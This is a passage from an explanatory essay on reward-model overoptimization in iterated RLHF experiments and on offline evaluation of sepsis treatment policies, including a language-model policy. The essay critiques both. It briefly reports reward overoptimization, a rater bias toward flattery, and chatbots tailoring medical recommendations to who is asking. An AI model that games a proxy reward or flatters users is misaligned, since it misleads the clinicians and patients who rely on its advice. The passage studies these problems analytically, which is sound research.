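Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of this process with a 410-million-parameter language model. In each round, the model generated pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model chose between them. In the first round, strong optimization eventually pushed the gold reward below zero. When each round restarted from the original language model, the gold reward in the fourth round stayed positive even far from that starting point.

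The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four. New comparisons shifted the range of responses that the reward model covered well, but in every round it became less accurate again once the language model had moved far enough from the responses in the reward model's training data.

How developers reuse comparisons from earlier rounds makes a large difference. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Sampling from every round, but only enough to match the size of one round, worked only slightly better than using the latest round alone, so the benefit of pooling seems to come mostly from having more comparisons, not from including older ones.

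Restarting the language model from its original version each round also helped. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's model, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold reward was no higher than zero in the last two rounds. By then its responses had become much less varied, so training with a better reward model had fewer alternatives to select from. Starting from a blend of earlier models worked better but did not fix the worst cases. A developer who finds a problem late may have to discard the trained model as well as correct the reward.

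Collecting new comparisons helps with poor coverage, but not with a bias the raters share, such as a preference for flattery. The experiment doesn't have this problem because its gold model is correct by definition.

### What trials could add

In medicine, the equivalent of a new round would be to treat patients according to the learned policy, record the results and learn a new policy from them. Doing this outside a trial would be unethical, and trials are slow.

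Trials do have one advantage that researchers could use more. If hospitals assign two treatments by the toss of a coin, any rule that chooses between them for each patient has a coverage coefficient of at most 2. About half the patients will have received the treatment that the rule would have chosen, and each of them gets a weight of 2. In a trial the size of VASSPR, with 3,959 patients, that would leave nearly 2,000 for testing an individualized rule, compared with the 25 that Gottesman and colleagues had. Nothing hidden could have influenced the assignment. (VASSPR itself assigned hospitals by month, not patients one at a time, so its results would be somewhat less precise.)

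Such data can test only rules that choose between the trial's treatments at the decision the trial randomized. They would not be enough to evaluate a program that picks one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. They could still show whether a program can identify the patients who benefit from an earlier start, which can't be determined from the records or the trial's average result.

### Why imitating doctors is not enough

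Some researchers now use language models to choose treatments, which combines the problems of both fields. A language model trained on medical notes learns what doctors usually do. Weisenthal argues that imitation alone can't solve the treatment problem, because it minimizes the difference from doctors' choices without considering what happens to patients. If doctors in some community used only cholesterol to decide whether to prescribe statins, a perfect imitator would do the same, whether or not this prevented heart attacks.

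Training the model on users' preferences does not solve this problem. A chatbot's recommendation may depend on who is asking, although the chance that a statin will help a given patient does not. Weisenthal cites evidence that chatbots give clinicians and insurance agents different recommendations. A fluent answer can also hide the fact that the model has not calculated the risks and benefits.

Imitation is still useful because it carries over whatever evidence the doctors relied on, and a program that follows the most common choice may avoid some individual doctors' mistakes. But to improve on good practice, a program needs information about outcomes. Weisenthal suggests taking it from follow-up notes and penalizing the program for moving too far from what clinicians do. This approach still has the problems of confounding and coverage, since the notes describe only the treatments that patients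 received.

### A language model for sepsis

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) combined imitation with learning from outcomes in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to imitate doctors' choices among the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Every four hours, the model proposes eight treatments, possibly with repeats, and a separate network picks the one with the highest estimated value. They trained that network on survival, using a form of implicit Q-learning.

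This is best-of-n sampling with doses in place of written answers. It keeps the choice fairly close to the language model's proposals, with a KL divergence of at most about 1.2 per decision. The method also adds some pessimism: the network makes two estimates of each treatment's value and uses the lower one. It also excludes treatments whose estimates differ too much, unless that is true of all eight proposals. Another language model writes an explanation after the choice is made, so the explanation can't influence the treatment, but it also doesn't show how the program chose it.

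Pei and colleagues tested the policy on 500 MIMIC-III patients, with a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death. A doubly robust estimate gave the policy a value of 0.881, compared with 0.667 for the clinicians, a difference of 0.214 (confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). If we ignore the discount, that difference would mean about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, in a group where only 15 per 100 died.

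The evaluation has the same weakness as the evaluations of the earlier sepsis programs. The effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500, and one patient had two-thirds of the total weight. The researchers limited the probability ratio at each decision to between 1/20 and 20, and 47% of the ratios reached one of these limits. The narrow confidence interval is hard to believe with such a small effective sample, and it leaves out the uncertainty from training the models. Without the rule on disagreement, the policy's estimated value was 1.022, which is impossible because no patient's reward can exceed 1.

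A second method, which used a fitted value model without importance weights, also estimated a higher value for the policy (0.685) than for the clinicians (0.567). But 15.2% of the patients died, and with about ten decisions per patient, that puts the clinicians' actual value at roughly 0.64. The method therefore underestimated the clinicians by about 0.07, more than half of the 0.118 advantage it found for the policy.

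The results support Weisenthal's argument in one respect. According to the second method, the language model that only imitated doctors was about as good as the doctors, and the estimated gain appeared when the value network chose among its proposals. The gain did not require a language model, since the estimated value was at least as high when Pei and colleagues replaced it with a small numerical network that imitated doctors. Ignoring proposals and choosing the highest-value treatment from all 25 gave nearly the same estimate, but 92% of the probability ratios then reached the limit. Staying near the doctors' choices made the policy easier to evaluate, but it was still too hard to evaluate adequately.

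Pei and colleagues also tried the system on 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, 34% of whom died. They kept the language model unchanged, retrained the value network on local records, and blended the policy with local doctors' habits to improve coverage. The estimated advantage fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172 that included zero. The researchers say the system would need prospective evaluation before any clinical use.
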